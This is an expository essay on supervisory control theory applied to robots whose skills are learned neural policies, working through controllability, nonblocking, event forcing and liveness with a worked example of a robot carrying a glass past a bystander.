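# Can a symbolic supervisor guarantee safety for compositions of learned skills?

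## Supervisors, events and learned skills

A symbolic supervisor for a robot is a small program that decides which of the robot's skills may start next. It receives discrete events, such as "the grasp succeeded" or "a person came near", tracks them in a finite model of the task, and blocks any skill that the model shows to be dangerous at that point. The skills themselves are often neural networks. A robot clearing a table might use one network to grasp a glass and another to carry it, while the supervisor checks the planner's choice of network before it runs. The mathematics comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the early 1980s with factories and communication networks in mind. Their paper *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987) presents the theory, which gives exact conditions under which a supervisor can keep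 a system safe without preventing it from finishing its work. It is harder to establish how much this guarantee means when neural networks control the robot's movements.

The direct approach would be to verify the networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for this. Many of them handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations, while the strongest robot policies use transformers and diffusion models. Researchers have begun trying to verify these larger architectures, and Manganaris and colleagues expect further progress to come partly from accepting weaker guarantees. Even with a better verifier, somebody would still have to define formally what a good grasp is, and such specifications get harder to write as the system gets harder to model.

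Researchers therefore prove properties of the program around the network instead of the network itself. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, argues for keeping explicit symbolic structure around learned skills because the skills alone give only weak guarantees about their outcomes. Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, take this approach at the level of motion. One controller tracks a path learned from human demonstrations. A second, computed in advance from a finite approximation of the arm's dynamics, overrides the first whenever its next command would risk a collision or keep the arm from reaching its goal. Their guarantee holds regardless of how the path was learned, but it requires the ability to replace a command, which a supervisor in Ramadge and Wonham's sense lacks.

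### Events, and the power to refuse them

The theory deals with discrete-event systems, which are always in one of a number of distinct states and jump to another when an event occurs, at unpredictable times. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, lists machine breakdowns and the arrival of packets among the typical events. The basic version of the theory ignores timing and records only the order of events, so a run of the system is a string of event names. Leaving out timing matters for a robot, because a grip that holds for two seconds may fail at ten, but it keeps the model simple enough for a computer to check exhaustively.

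A finite automaton defines which strings of events can occur. It has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a finite set of events E, a set of marked states Qₘ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for a state and an event. The function is partial, and an event cannot occur in a state where δ is undefined for it. The plant, written P, is the automaton that describes everything the unsupervised system can do. Its closed behaviour 𝓛(P) contains every string that traces a path from q₀, and its marked behaviour 𝓛ₘ(P) contains those strings whose path ends in a marked state. The modeller marks a state to indicate that a task is complete there, though the system may continue afterwards.

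Ramadge and Wonham's first example is a machine that can be idle, working or down. Once it starts work, it either finishes and returns to idle, or breaks down and returns to idle only after a repair. Idle is the marked state, so the marked strings are whole work cycles, including those with a breakdown and repair. Control engineers at first disliked this style of model. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall an anonymous reviewer who wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The main paper was accepted only by the third journal it was sent to.

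A supervisor can prevent controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown or a lost packet. The set of uncontrollable events is written U. A supervisor S is a function that takes the history s of events so far and returns the set S(s) of events it permits next, which must always include all of U. The supervised system, S/P, builds strings one event at a time, starting from the empty string. A string s may continue with an event e only if the plant can produce e at that point and S(s) contains e.

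Under this definition, a supervisor cannot make an event occur. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) compares supervisors to parents, who "can disable options, but they cannot 'make things happen'". Its example is a coffee machine with two legal recipes: one round of grinding and two of brewing, or two of grinding and three of brewing. After the first round of grinding, the supervisor permits both more grinding and the start of brewing. Which one happens, and so which coffee the customer gets, depends on something inside the machine that the model leaves out. After the second round, the supervisor disables further grinding. On a robot, a planner chooses among the permitted events. The planner may be a search algorithm, a language model or a fixed script, and the supervisor works the same way with any of them. If the planner proposes nothing,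 the robot stands still.

This limit matters most while a skill is running. Suppose a glass begins to slip while a robot is carrying it across a room. A designer can give the model a controllable event called "abort", and the supervisor can permit it, but permitting the abort does not ensure that it happens before the glass falls. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, extend the theory with forcible events, which a supervisor can trigger and which pre-empt uncontrollable ones. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) shows that this extension makes decisions harder to compute when sensors leave the supervisor unsure which of several histories has occurred. A classical supervisor can typically combine what each history calls for using simple set operations, but a supervisor with forcing cannot. Wonham and his co-authors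 hold that the original theory can model forcing where a designer needs it. Without some way to force events, the supervisor can prevent the drop only by refusing to let the robot start a skill that could end in one.

### How a learned skill becomes events

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has a definition of a skill that fits this scheme well. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an *option* as three things:

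- an initiation set I, the states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which picks the low-level actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their open-the-door option has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, a termination condition β for recognising that the door is open, and an initiation set that contains only states with a door present. A condition that depends only on the current state cannot express a timeout, so they also allow β to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. To run two options in sequence, the agent follows the first until it stops and then follows the second. The handoff fails if the first stops outside the second's initiation set, and the agent then responds by "omitting" the second.

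On a real robot, nobody knows the initiation set exactly. *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer, 2022) treats opening a door as three options (grasp the handle, rotate it, pull) and trains a classifier for each to estimate the probability that the skill will succeed from a given state. A state that satisfies none of the classifiers is a failure state, from which the robot has no skill to continue with. When the robot was uncertain where the handle was, running the three skills blindly opened a real door 75% of the time. Adding learned recovery skills raised that to 90%, but one attempt in ten still failed, and a supervisor cannot command a skill to succeed.

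This is why a modeller splits a skill into two kinds of event. The start is a controllable event, provided that the robot's software holds the skill back until the supervisor permits it. Each way the skill can end is a separate, uncontrollable event. The termination condition specifies when the skill stops but not how well it went, so the modeller has to sort the possible stopping states into a few classes (firm grip, loose grip, no grip) and name an event for each. The list has to be complete, because an ending missing from it cannot occur in the model. A timeout helps by ensuring that the skill eventually ends.

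The model omits the policy π. The rest resembles Ramadge and Wonham's machine, which starts work and then finishes or breaks down. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the supervisor's program, as long as the list of endings stays correct. The supervisor also needs a report of which ending occurred. Quartey trains skills that output a prediction of their own symbolic effects along with the motion, and a separate classifier on the camera image could do the same job. In either case, the supervisor relies on one learned component to report on another, so its information about the world is no more accurate than that report.

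### A robot, a glass and a table

The rest of the argument uses one small plant. A robot has three skills: "grasp" picks up a glass from a table, "carry" takes it to a person, and "put back" sets a badly held glass down again. The plant has nine states:

- T: the glass is on the table. This is the initial state.
- G: the grasp skill is running.
- H: the robot holds the glass firmly.
- L: the robot holds the glass loosely.
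- CH and CL: the carry skill is running, with a firm grip or a loose one.
- B: the put-back skill is running.
- D: the person has the glass. This is the only marked state.
- X: the glass has fallen. This is the forbidden state.

| From | Event | To | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | start grasp | G | controllable |
| G | firm | H | uncontrollable |
| G | loose | L | uncontrollable |
| G | miss | T | uncontrollable |
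| H | start carry | CH | controllable |
| CH | delivered | D | uncontrollable |
| L | start carry | CL | controllable |
| CL | delivered | D | uncontrollable |
| CL | dropped | X | uncontrollable |
| L | start put back | B | controllable |
| B | returned | T | uncontrollable |

D and X have no outgoing transitions. The marked behaviour includes the strings "start grasp, firm, start carry, delivered" and "start grasp, loose, start carry, delivered". In the second, the robot risks carrying with a loose grip and still delivers. In general, a marked string consists of any number of failed rounds (each either a miss or a loose grip followed by a put-back), then a grasp that ends firm or loose, then a carry that ends in delivery.

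The supervisor can refuse four of the eleven transitions, and one of those four matters for the glass. Once the robot starts to carry a loosely held glass, the plant is in CL, where both possible events are uncontrollable. The supervisor therefore has to act earlier, in L, by refusing "start carry" and permitting "start put back". The table is enough to find this refusal in a plant this small, and a fixed-point computation finds the refusals in a larger one. Each state and event lead to exactly one next state, so a supervisor that observes every event can always track the plant's current state and apply the refusals without storing the whole history.

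Several of these rows make optimistic assumptions, such as that a firmly held glass never falls and that putting a glass back always works. The model also assumes that nobody walks into the robot's path. A modeller who wants to include a person can write a second automaton with two states, near and away, whose events are all uncontrollable. Combining the two automata gives 9 × 2 = 18 states. Plants grow quickly as components are added. Wonham and colleagues estimate that ten machines with five states each already make a plant of about ten million states. The time needed to compute a supervisor is polynomial in the number of states, as Ramadge and Wonham note, but the number of states can be exponential in the number of components. Designers therefore have to work to keep a model small and checkable, mostly by leaving things out.

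### Three promises

People who say that a supervisor "guarantees" a robot's behaviour may mean any of three things, and the glass separates them.

The first is safety, which means that nothing bad happens. In the example, no string the supervised system can produce may lead to X. A supervisor that always refuses "start grasp" meets this requirement, but the glass stays on the table. Ehlers and colleagues point out more generally that if any supervisor can keep a system within its safe behaviours, so can the one that refuses everything it can, which makes safety alone a poor requirement.

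The second promise is that the task can still finish. The supervised system is nonblocking if, from every state it can reach, some permitted sequence of events leads to a marked state. Formally, every string in 𝓛(S/P) is the beginning of a string in 𝓛(S/P) that ends in a marked state. The supervisor that refuses every grasp breaks this promise, because nothing then leads from T to D. The supervisor that refuses only "start carry" in L keeps it, because from L the robot can put the glass back, try again and deliver. However, nonblocking requires only that a sequence to D exists, and that sequence may depend on uncontrollable events going the right way, such as a firm grip on the next attempt.

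The third promise is that the task will finish, whatever the uncontrollable events do. The user guide to MTSA, a tool that computes supervisors, warns under *Supervisory Control* that its solutions keep marked states reachable but don't ensure that the system ever reaches one. In the glass example, no supervisor can ensure this, even one that uses the full history. If every grasp so far has missed, the glass is on the table. If the supervisor then forbids another grasp, the robot is stuck, and if it permits one, that grasp may miss too. So under any supervisor, some run never reaches D.

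To get the third promise, a designer has to assume something about the skills that the transition table does not contain. Reactive synthesis, a related field that also computes controllers from specifications, lets designers write such assumptions into the specification. They could assume, for instance, that the grasp never fails more than five times in a row. They could instead assume that every attempt ends in a firm grip with probability at least 0.75, whatever happened before. The chance of five attempts without a firm grip is then at most 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. However, earlier failures may make another failure more likely, because a network that missed the glass due to a reflection receives an image of the same glass in the same light when it tries again.

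## Controllability: which skills the supervisor must refuse to start

The supervisor must refuse to start a loose carry, because it cannot prevent the drop once the carry begins. Ramadge and Wonham generalised this reasoning into a condition called controllability, which determines whether any supervisor can enforce a given requirement and, if none can, how much of the requirement the designer has to give up.

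### The condition

A requirement K is a set of finished runs that the designer would accept, chosen from the plant's marked behaviour 𝓛ₘ(P). For the glass, K can be the set of all runs that end in a delivery. Let K̄ be the set of all beginnings of strings in K, including the empty string and the complete strings. A history is in K̄ as long as some acceptable ending remains possible. K is controllable if the following holds for every history s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event u:

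if su ∈ 𝓛(P), then su ∈ K̄.

K is controllable if no uncontrollable event leads from a permitted history to a forbidden one. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) restates the classical theorem that, for a nonempty K, a nonblocking supervisor that allows exactly the finished runs in K exists if and only if K is controllable. If K is not controllable, the plant can leave K̄ through an event that the supervisor cannot refuse. If K is controllable, every step out of K̄ is a controllable event, and the supervisor refuses only those steps.

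The set of all deliveries is not controllable. The history "start grasp, loose, start carry" is in K̄ because "delivered" may come next. But "dropped" may also come next, and no delivery follows a drop. The designer therefore has to exclude every delivery made with a loose grip, since the supervisor cannot permit them without also permitting drops after the same history.

### Why a most permissive solution exists

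Liu and colleagues illustrate what remains of a requirement using the example of a robot that moves between numbered locations towards a goal. At two of the locations, a disturbance can push the robot. Three routes reach the goal without entering the danger zone, but one passes through a location from which the disturbance could push the robot into the zone, so the supervisor must rule that route out. The other two routes are controllable, both individually and as a set. One of them depends on the disturbance, because after the robot's first move the supervisor refuses both moves the robot could make next, leaving only the push.

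Combining the two safe routes works because the union of controllable sets is controllable. Any history s that the union permits is the beginning of a string in at least one of the sets, say K₁. Because K₁ is controllable, any uncontrollable event that can follow s leads to another history that K₁ permits, so the union permits it too. The union of all the controllable subsets of K is therefore controllable and contains every other controllable subset. It is called the supremal controllable sublanguage of K, written sup C(K), and the supervisor that enforces it is maximally permissive. If sup C(K) is empty, no nonblocking supervisor can enforce any part of K.

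For a robot with a planner, this means the supervisor never has to refuse a skill merely as a precaution. The argument assumes that the supervisor observes every event. If some events are hidden, permitting a skill may be safe after one history but dangerous after another that looks the same to the supervisor, and combining two safe supervisors can produce an unsafe one.

### Working backwards from the fallen glass

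When the requirement is to avoid certain states, a computer can find the refusals by working backwards. Let W₀ be the set of forbidden states. Each round adds the states from which a single uncontrollable event leads into the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {q ∈ Q : δ(q, u) ∈ Wₖ for some u ∈ U}.

The plant has finitely many states, so the set stops growing after some round, which gives a final set W. The supervisor refuses every controllable event that leads from a state outside W to a state inside it. From each state in W, some sequence of uncontrollable events leads to a forbidden state, so every safe supervisor must keep the plant out of W. These refusals are enough to do so because no uncontrollable event leads into W from outside. If the initial state lies in W, no safe supervisor exists.

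For the glass, W₀ contains only X. The first round adds CL, because "dropped" leads from CL to X. The second round adds nothing, because the only event that leads into CL is "start carry" from L, and that event is controllable. The supervisor therefore refuses "start carry" in L. It allows the same skill in H, because the plant in CH can only continue with "delivered". The full algorithm also removes any state that can no longer reach a marked state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Here it removes none for that reason, because the seven remaining states can all still reach D.

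This computation does not use the probability of a drop. The transition table records only that "dropped" can happen in CL, so the supervisor refuses a loose carry whether it fails every second time or once in a million. Suppose it fails once in a million times, and half of all grasps end firm and half loose. Refusing loose carries then raises the average number of grasps per delivery from one to two and prevents one broken glass in two million deliveries. A designer who would rather take that risk can express this in the table only by deleting "dropped".

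### A bystander in the doorway

Suppose the robot's route runs through a doorway, and a bystander may step into the doorway at any time. In the two-state automaton for a person, "near" now means standing in the doorway, and the uncontrollable events are "steps in" and "steps out". We add a forbidden collision state to the combined plant's 18 states, making 19. An uncontrollable event, "collision", leads to it from every state in which the robot is carrying and the bystander is near.

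| Round | States added to W | Event responsible |
|---|---|---|
| start | X (bystander near or away), collision | forbidden by the designer |
| 1 | CL (near or away) | dropped |
| 1 | CH with the bystander near | collision |
| 2 | CH with the bystander away | steps in |
| 3 | none | |

Every state in which the robot carries the glass is now in W, so the supervisor must refuse "start carry" in H as well as in L, wherever the bystander is. The robot may still pick the glass up and put it down, but it can no longer reach D, so no supervisor can keep the system both safe and able to finish. Checking that the doorway is empty before the carry starts does not help, because "steps in" can happen a moment later. The same result holds for any robot whose skills cannot be interrupted in a building where people walk about, if the model includes them.

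### Forcing a stop

The solution is to let the supervisor interrupt the carry. This requires an event "stop" that leads from CH back to H, where the robot stands still with the glass firmly in its grip. The extension by Reniers and Cai lets the supervisor force such an event. Forcibility and controllability are independent properties. For example, if the robot has a red button that anyone may press, "stop" is forcible but uncontrollable, because the supervisor can trigger it but cannot prevent a person from triggering it.

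Reniers and Cai call a requirement K forcibly controllable if every history s in K̄ meets at least one of two conditions:

- every uncontrollable event that can follow s leads to a history in K̄;
- some forcible event leads from s to a history in K̄, and no event that is not forcible does.

The last clause states the drawback of forcing. A forced stop pre-empts not only the collision but also a delivery that might have happened at the same moment.

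Unions of forcibly controllable sets are also forcibly controllable, so the argument for a largest solution still applies. In the backward computation, a state now enters W only if an uncontrollable event leads from it into W and it has no forcible event that leads outside W. The algorithm must also record where it relies on forcing, because a later round may add the state reached by the forced event to W, and the forcing state must then be added too. The worst-case time grows with |Q|²·|E|, as it does without forcing. Full observation is again needed to guarantee a single best supervisor. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* proves that when some events are hidden there can be several best forcing supervisors, none more permissive than the others.

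In the doorway, the state where the robot is carrying and the bystander is near now stays out of W, because "stop" leads from it to H. The carrying state with the bystander away is therefore also safe, so the supervisor can allow "start carry" with a firm grip. If the bystander steps in, the supervisor forces the stop, and the robot can start again once the doorway is clear. D is reachable again, although a bystander who steps in during every attempt can still prevent the delivery indefinitely.

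This repair works only because an observable event, "steps in", comes between the start of the carry and the harm. If the designer had forbidden the bystander's mere presence during a carry, "steps in" would itself lead to a forbidden state, and the supervisor could pre-empt it only by stopping every carry before anybody appeared. The loosely held glass has the same problem. The model has no event between starting the carry and "dropped", so if a stop were added to CL, the supervisor would permit the loose carry and halt it immediately, which achieves little. The stop would help only if the robot had a sensor that reports "slipping" and could react fast enough to save the glass.

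Forcing also lets a supervisor permit more in factories, the theory's original application. In one of Reniers and Cai's examples, a machine passes parts to a second machine through a buffer that holds one part. A conventional supervisor must not start the first machine while the buffer is full, because that machine could finish before the second has taken the waiting part. If the supervisor can force the second machine to start, it can allow both to work. Wonham and Cai obtain the same result in their textbook by transforming the plant and then applying the original theory. Reniers and Cai object that the transformation can add states and must be applied to the combined plant rather than to the separate components that engineers write.

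### What a learned policy must offer

In the untimed model, a forced event such as "stop" always comes first, so it pre-empts "collision". On a robot, the software has to detect the bystander, stop executing the policy's commands and bring the machine to rest before the collision. A robot that travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.7 metres to stop. If the bystander steps in half a metre ahead, the robot hits them. A policy that outputs several motor commands at a time delays the stop further unless the software can discard the commands it has not yet executed.

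The state after the stop must also be safe. A wheeled robot holding a glass upright can stand still, but a two-legged robot stopped halfway through a step will fall, and an arm stopped halfway through pouring hot water will go on pouring. For robots like these, "stop" must mean a longer manoeuvre under a trusted fallback controller, and an engineer must show that this controller works from any state in which the policy might be interrupted. The arrow from CH back to H is correct only if the carry skill can restart from where the robot halted, which a policy trained on demonstrations that begin at the table may not be able to do.

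In ROS 2, a widely used platform for robot programs, a long-running operation such as a drive or an arm movement is called an action. A client program sends a goal, and a server program accepts or rejects it. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) built a monitor that sits between the two. The monitor can reject a goal before the server accepts it. After that, it can only request cancellation, and blocking the server's progress messages does not stop the action. The start of an action is therefore fully controllable. The cancellation is forcible only if the server stops soon enough after the request, which somebody has to establish for each skill.

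Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated mobile robot that picked up a box and drove five metres. After two metres, a script requested that the gripper open. The monitor refused the request and the robot drove on holding the box, which it dropped when run without the monitor. In a separate benchmark of very short actions, the monitor added about 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, excluding the time to evaluate rules. That is negligible for a carry that lasts several seconds. They wrote the rules by hand, and each rule concerned a request that was wrong at the moment it arrived. A rule that rejects only immediately harmful requests would let the loose carry start, because nothing has fallen yet. Identifying that the carry must be refused requires the backward computation, or an engineer who has done the same reasoning.

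### Synthesized supervisors on robots and assembly lines

Existing tools can do that computation. One is CIF, a modelling language and toolset from the open-source Eclipse ESCET project. Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues (2025) describe the purpose as letting engineers concentrate on what a system should do instead of how. The engineer models the components and the requirements, and the tool computes a supervisor that, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Supervisory controller synthesis*, restricts the system no more than necessary.

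Torta, Reniers and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis-based engineering of supervisory controllers for ROS-based applications*, applied this approach to ROS. They wrote generic automata for the kinds of component found in ROS programs, used these as the plant, and synthesized a supervisor that coordinates a mobile robot's navigation modules. In simulations and on a real robot, the control loop was short enough on average for high-level decisions. *Synthesis-Based Engineering of Supervisory Controllers for Autonomous Robotic Navigation* (2021) reports that the generated supervisor reacted about twenty times faster than the same supervisor implemented in a conventional framework, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Wesselink, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *RoboSC*, added a specialised language for synthesizing supervisors for ROS applications. Torta and colleagues guarantee that the model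 meets its requirements, but this guarantee applies to the robot only to the extent that the automata describe the components correctly. A learned skill could replace a navigation module in such a plant if it reported how it ended in the same form.

*Identification of Minimally Restrictive Assembly Sequences using Supervisory Control Theory* (Vinetti and Fabian, 2025) applies the same division to assembly work, modeling each task with a controllable start and an uncontrollable completion. The example has five tasks that must each be done once, a screwing operation that can be repeated, and rules about order. The combined automaton has 33 states and 45 transitions. From one state, the rules permit no next step. An uncontrollable completion leads to that state, so the tool, Supremica, also removes the state before it. After minimization, the supervisor has 25 states and 34 transitions and allows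 every order of work that respects the rules. Vinetti and Fabian see this as an advantage over planners that return one optimal sequence, because a worker who is missing a part can switch to another permitted order.

### Choosing which machine does the job

The same theory can determine which of several devices should carry out each step, a problem AI researchers call behaviour composition. Each device is a finite automaton that may respond to a command in more than one way. Together, the devices should imitate a target system that does not exist. A controller receives requests one at a time and delegates each to a device. It must be able to keep doing this for ever, whatever the user requests within the target's rules and however the devices respond.

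Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016), in *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, reduce this problem to supervisor synthesis. In their plant, each job consists of three events: the request, which is uncontrollable because the user chooses it; the delegation, which is controllable; and the device's resulting state, which is uncontrollable. The marked states are those with no job pending. The requirement K is the plant's whole marked behaviour, so the supervisor only has to keep every job completable. Felli and colleagues prove that a working controller exists exactly when sup C(K) is nonempty, and that the resulting supervisor permits every delegation that any correct controller would make. If a device fails, the program running the system may therefore find another delegation among those already permitted.

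Their example is a mine with a truck that may break down on the way, a loader that may need repair after unloading, and an old excavator that needs repair after every load. At one point, either the loader or the excavator could take a loading job without getting stuck immediately, but only choosing the excavator leaves the system able to serve all later requests. The supervisor refuses the loader for the same reason it refuses the loose carry. The method takes time exponential in the number of devices, and no method can do better in the worst case.

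When no controller can serve every request, Felli and colleagues reclassify the requests as controllable, so that the supervisor may refuse some of them without any change to the devices. For devices that always respond to a command in the same way, this yields the largest part of the target that the devices can serve.

### Which outcomes belong in the model

For learned skills, the result depends mainly on which endings the modeller lists. If "dropped" is missing from CL, the supervisor permits loose carries and glasses will fall. The theorem still holds, because no glass can fall in the modelled plant. If the modeller instead lists "dropped" for both CL and CH, because even a firm grip sometimes fails, then CH enters W and the supervisor has to refuse every carry. No supervisor can then deliver the glass safely, even with a forced stop, because the drop comes without warning.

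Felli and colleagues show the same collapse with a machine that may break down whenever it is on. If the machine is required to run without breakdowns, the supremal controllable sublanguage contains only the empty string, so the machine stays off. A requirement that the machine never be dismantled doesn't force it to stay off, because dismantling is controllable. After a breakdown, the supervisor refuses "dismantle" and permits "repair". Designers can often rewrite a requirement so that it restricts a controllable event. No supervisor can guarantee that the robot will never grasp a glass loosely, but it can easily ensure that the robot never carries a glass that it reports as loose.

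Some models avoid the problem by listing hardly any failures. In Vinetti and Fabian's plant, once a task has started, it can only be completed. That simplification is reasonable for planning the order of manual work but would be a poor one for a neural grasping policy. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) builds failure outcomes into its models of robot skills, though its supervisors come from reactive synthesis rather than Ramadge and Wonham's theory. Its examples of causes include a closed door, a broken camera and a low battery, which retraining a policy would not remove.

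Test data can only lengthen the list. Liu and colleagues study what a supervisor can guarantee when the plant is unknown and the designer has only a record of observed runs and a set of runs known to be impossible. Their supervisor has to work for every plant that fits this information. Further observations rule out plants that cannot produce what was seen, but they never rule out a plant that can do more. Under this standard, a thousand firm carries without a drop do not justify leaving "dropped" out of CH. The designer needs a separate reason to believe that a drop is impossible, such as a gripper that locks mechanically.

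Few learned skills come with a reason of that kind, so in practice the modeller leaves out endings that seem rare enough. This choice depends on probabilities, which the backward computation ignores. If a firm carry drops the glass once in a thousand times and the model omits this, a robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day will break a glass about every ten days, even though its supervisor works as designed. The modeller can prevent some of these breakages by splitting an ending. If most of the drops happen with wet glasses, "firm" can become "firm and dry" and "firm and wet", and only the second leads to a state in which "dropped" is possible. The supervisor then refuses to carry wet glasses and allows the rest, if the robot can tell when a glass is wet.

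## Nonblocking: keeping the task finishable

Preventing the robot from carrying wet glasses reduces breakage, but the supervisor must also leave the robot a way to finish its task. In the glass example, "start put back" is available only with a loose grip, so a robot holding a wet glass firmly would be stuck. The nonblocking condition rules out such dead ends. The backward search from the forbidden states cannot guarantee this condition alone, because blocking an action for safety can create a new dead end.

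Liu and colleagues write the nonblocking condition as an equation. Let M be the marked behaviour of the supervised system and M̄ the set of all beginnings of strings in M. The supervised system is nonblocking if

𝓛(S/P) = M̄.

Every string in M̄ is in 𝓛(S/P), so the condition only excludes histories that have no successful ending. Such a history leads either to a deadlock, where no event can occur, or to a livelock, where events continue but the task can never finish. Before the robot at the doorway had a "stop", it could enter a livelock in which it kept grasping the glass loosely and putting it back but could never deliver it.

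### Removing unsafe states and dead ends together

The standard algorithm keeps a set R of states that the supervisor may let the plant enter. R starts as all the states except the forbidden ones, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Remove every state from which no path inside R leads to a marked state.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of R, and repeat this step until no such state is left.

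The algorithm stops when a full round removes no states from R. The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads out of R. If the initial state is no longer in R, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

The steps have to alternate because each can give the other more states to remove. Removing an unsafe state may cut another state's only route to the goal, and once that dead end is removed, a third state may have to be removed too because an uncontrollable event leads from it to the dead end. If no path inside R leads from a state to a marked state, a supervisor that lets the plant reach that state must later either let it leave R or leave the task unfinished. Every removal is therefore unavoidable, which makes the result maximally permissive. Reniers and Cai use the same loop for supervisors that can force events, with their forcing rule built into the second step.

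In the original glass plant, the algorithm removes only X and CL. Now suppose the robot has no "put back" skill, so state B and its two transitions disappear. X is outside R from the start, and the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Dead ends removed | Removed because of an uncontrollable event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | CL ("dropped" leads to X) |
| 2 | L (its only event leads to CL) | G ("loose" leads to L) |
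| 3 | T (its only event leads to G) | none |
| 4 | none | none |

The states H, CH and D remain, but the robot can reach them only by grasping the glass, and any grasp may end loose. The supervisor would have to disable "start grasp", which would make the table a dead end, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

The backward search of the previous section would have stopped after removing CL. The resulting supervisor permits the grasp and refuses the loose carry, so no glass ever falls. But if half of all grasps end loose, the robot gets stuck at the table after half of them, holding a glass that it may not carry and cannot put down. The joint computation reveals this problem at design time, when it is still easy to fix by giving the robot a skill that it can use from L.

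The answer also depends on which states the designer marks. Suppose the designer marks T as well as D, because a glass left on the table is an acceptable outcome. T then remains after the third round, and a supervisor that never lets the robot grasp anything counts as nonblocking.

Nonblocking can also fail when a program picks one event from those the supervisor permits. Reniers and Cai warn that a correct supervisor does not always give a correct implementation, and they single out nonblocking as the problem. Suppose the robot could also put back a firmly held glass. The supervisor would permit both "start carry" and "start put back" in H, and D would stay reachable. But a planner that always chose to put the glass back would never reach D. If the planner is a fixed script, engineers can add it to the model and check the combination. They have no comparable model of how a language model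 will choose, so the guarantee then covers only what the robot is permitted to do.

### Supervisors that block each other

Designers usually write several requirements, and synthesizing a supervisor for each takes less computation than synthesizing one for all of them together. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes this modular approach and its main risk, which is that the combined supervisors may block even if each one is nonblocking. Safety does carry over to the combination. When supervisors run together, an event can occur only if all of them permit it, and disabling more events cannot make a safe system unsafe.

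Suppose two robots deliver glasses from a kitchen, and each needs the only tray. One supervisor lets only one robot hold the tray at a time, and another lets only one robot into the kitchen at a time. Each robot keeps the tray and its place in the kitchen until it has finished its delivery. Either supervisor alone is nonblocking, because a waiting robot gets its turn when the other has finished. Together they can block, because one robot can take the tray and wait to enter the kitchen while the other stands in the kitchen waiting for the tray.

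An engineer can repair this by computing a coordinator, an additional supervisor that here would keep one robot out of the kitchen while the other holds the tray outside. According to *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, a suitable coordinator makes the whole collection nonblocking and keeps it maximally permissive. However, *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016) notes that coordinators are likely to grow with the number of components, and that finding the smallest set of events for a coordinator to work with is NP-hard.

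Somebody first has to find out whether the supervisors conflict. Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, shows how the difficulty depends on the way the components interact:

- For a single deterministic automaton, the check takes time proportional to its size.
- Components that share no events cannot block each other.
- If many components share exactly one event, such as the tick of a common clock, the check is NP-complete.
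- If they share events freely, it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Neither hard case has a known efficient algorithm, but the worst case is a poor guide to small robots. Masopust cites a checker that handled several practical systems with 100 million states on standard computers. The plant made from ten five-state machines has about a tenth as many states.

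### Retrying for ever

With "put back" restored, the glass supervisor is safe and nonblocking, but the robot may keep grasping the glass loosely and putting it back forever. The supervisor does not provide liveness, which *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) defines as the guarantee that the system will keep returning to a marked state.

Liveness is harder to compute, and it often has no maximally permissive solution. Suppose the robot may also wait at the table, and "wait" is a controllable event. A supervisor that limits the robot to ten waits before the grasp, or any other finite number, does not prevent delivery. But a maximally permissive supervisor would have to allow everything any of these supervisors allows, so it could never refuse the next wait, and the robot could wait forever. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1)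 Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, work around this by first computing maximally permissive controllers that only avoid hopeless states, one group of components at a time. They enforce progress in a last step. Their method solved problems up to 1,000 times larger than those solved by the usual method, which builds the whole plant first.

In the glass example, even a supervisor that enforces progress can guarantee delivery only under an assumption about the skills, usually a fairness assumption. For the grasp, it could be that if the robot starts the skill infinitely often, the skill ends in a firm grip infinitely often. Under this assumption, the robot delivers the glass as long as the planner keeps proposing permitted skills. A run that never reached D would have to keep returning to T and start infinitely many grasps. At least one grasp would end in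 a firm grip, so the run would reach H, where the only way forward is a carry that ends in delivery.

Fairness is a reasonable assumption if each attempt has some minimum chance of success, whatever happened before. Learned skills may violate this condition without their average success rate revealing it. Suppose a grasp works 75% of the time on 95% of glasses and never works on the other 5%, perhaps because the network cannot detect them against a white tablecloth. Its average success rate is about 71%, which is consistent with random failures across all glasses. But after five failures in a row on the same glass, the probability that the glass is an impossible one rises from 5% to about 98%. For the impossible glasses, the fairness assumption is false and retrying achieves nothing.

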